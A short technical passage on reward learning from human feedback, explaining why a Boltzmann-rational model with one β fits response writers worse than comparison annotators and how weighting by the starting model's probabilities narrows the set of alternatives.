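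The assumption is also harder to defend for people who write responses than for people who compare them. Suppose only one of the 10⁹⁴ responses is good and all the others have a reward of zero. With β = 1, a writer produces the good response half the time only if its reward is about 216. An annotator with the same β and the same reward would practically never choose a bad response over the good one, but real annotators make mistakes. A learner that combines written responses with comparisons therefore needs a different β for each, or a narrower set of alternatives for the writer. One way to narrow the set is to weight responses by their probability under the starting model, as the formula with π₀ does. Nearly all of the 10⁹⁴ responses are gibberish that the starting model would almost never produce.
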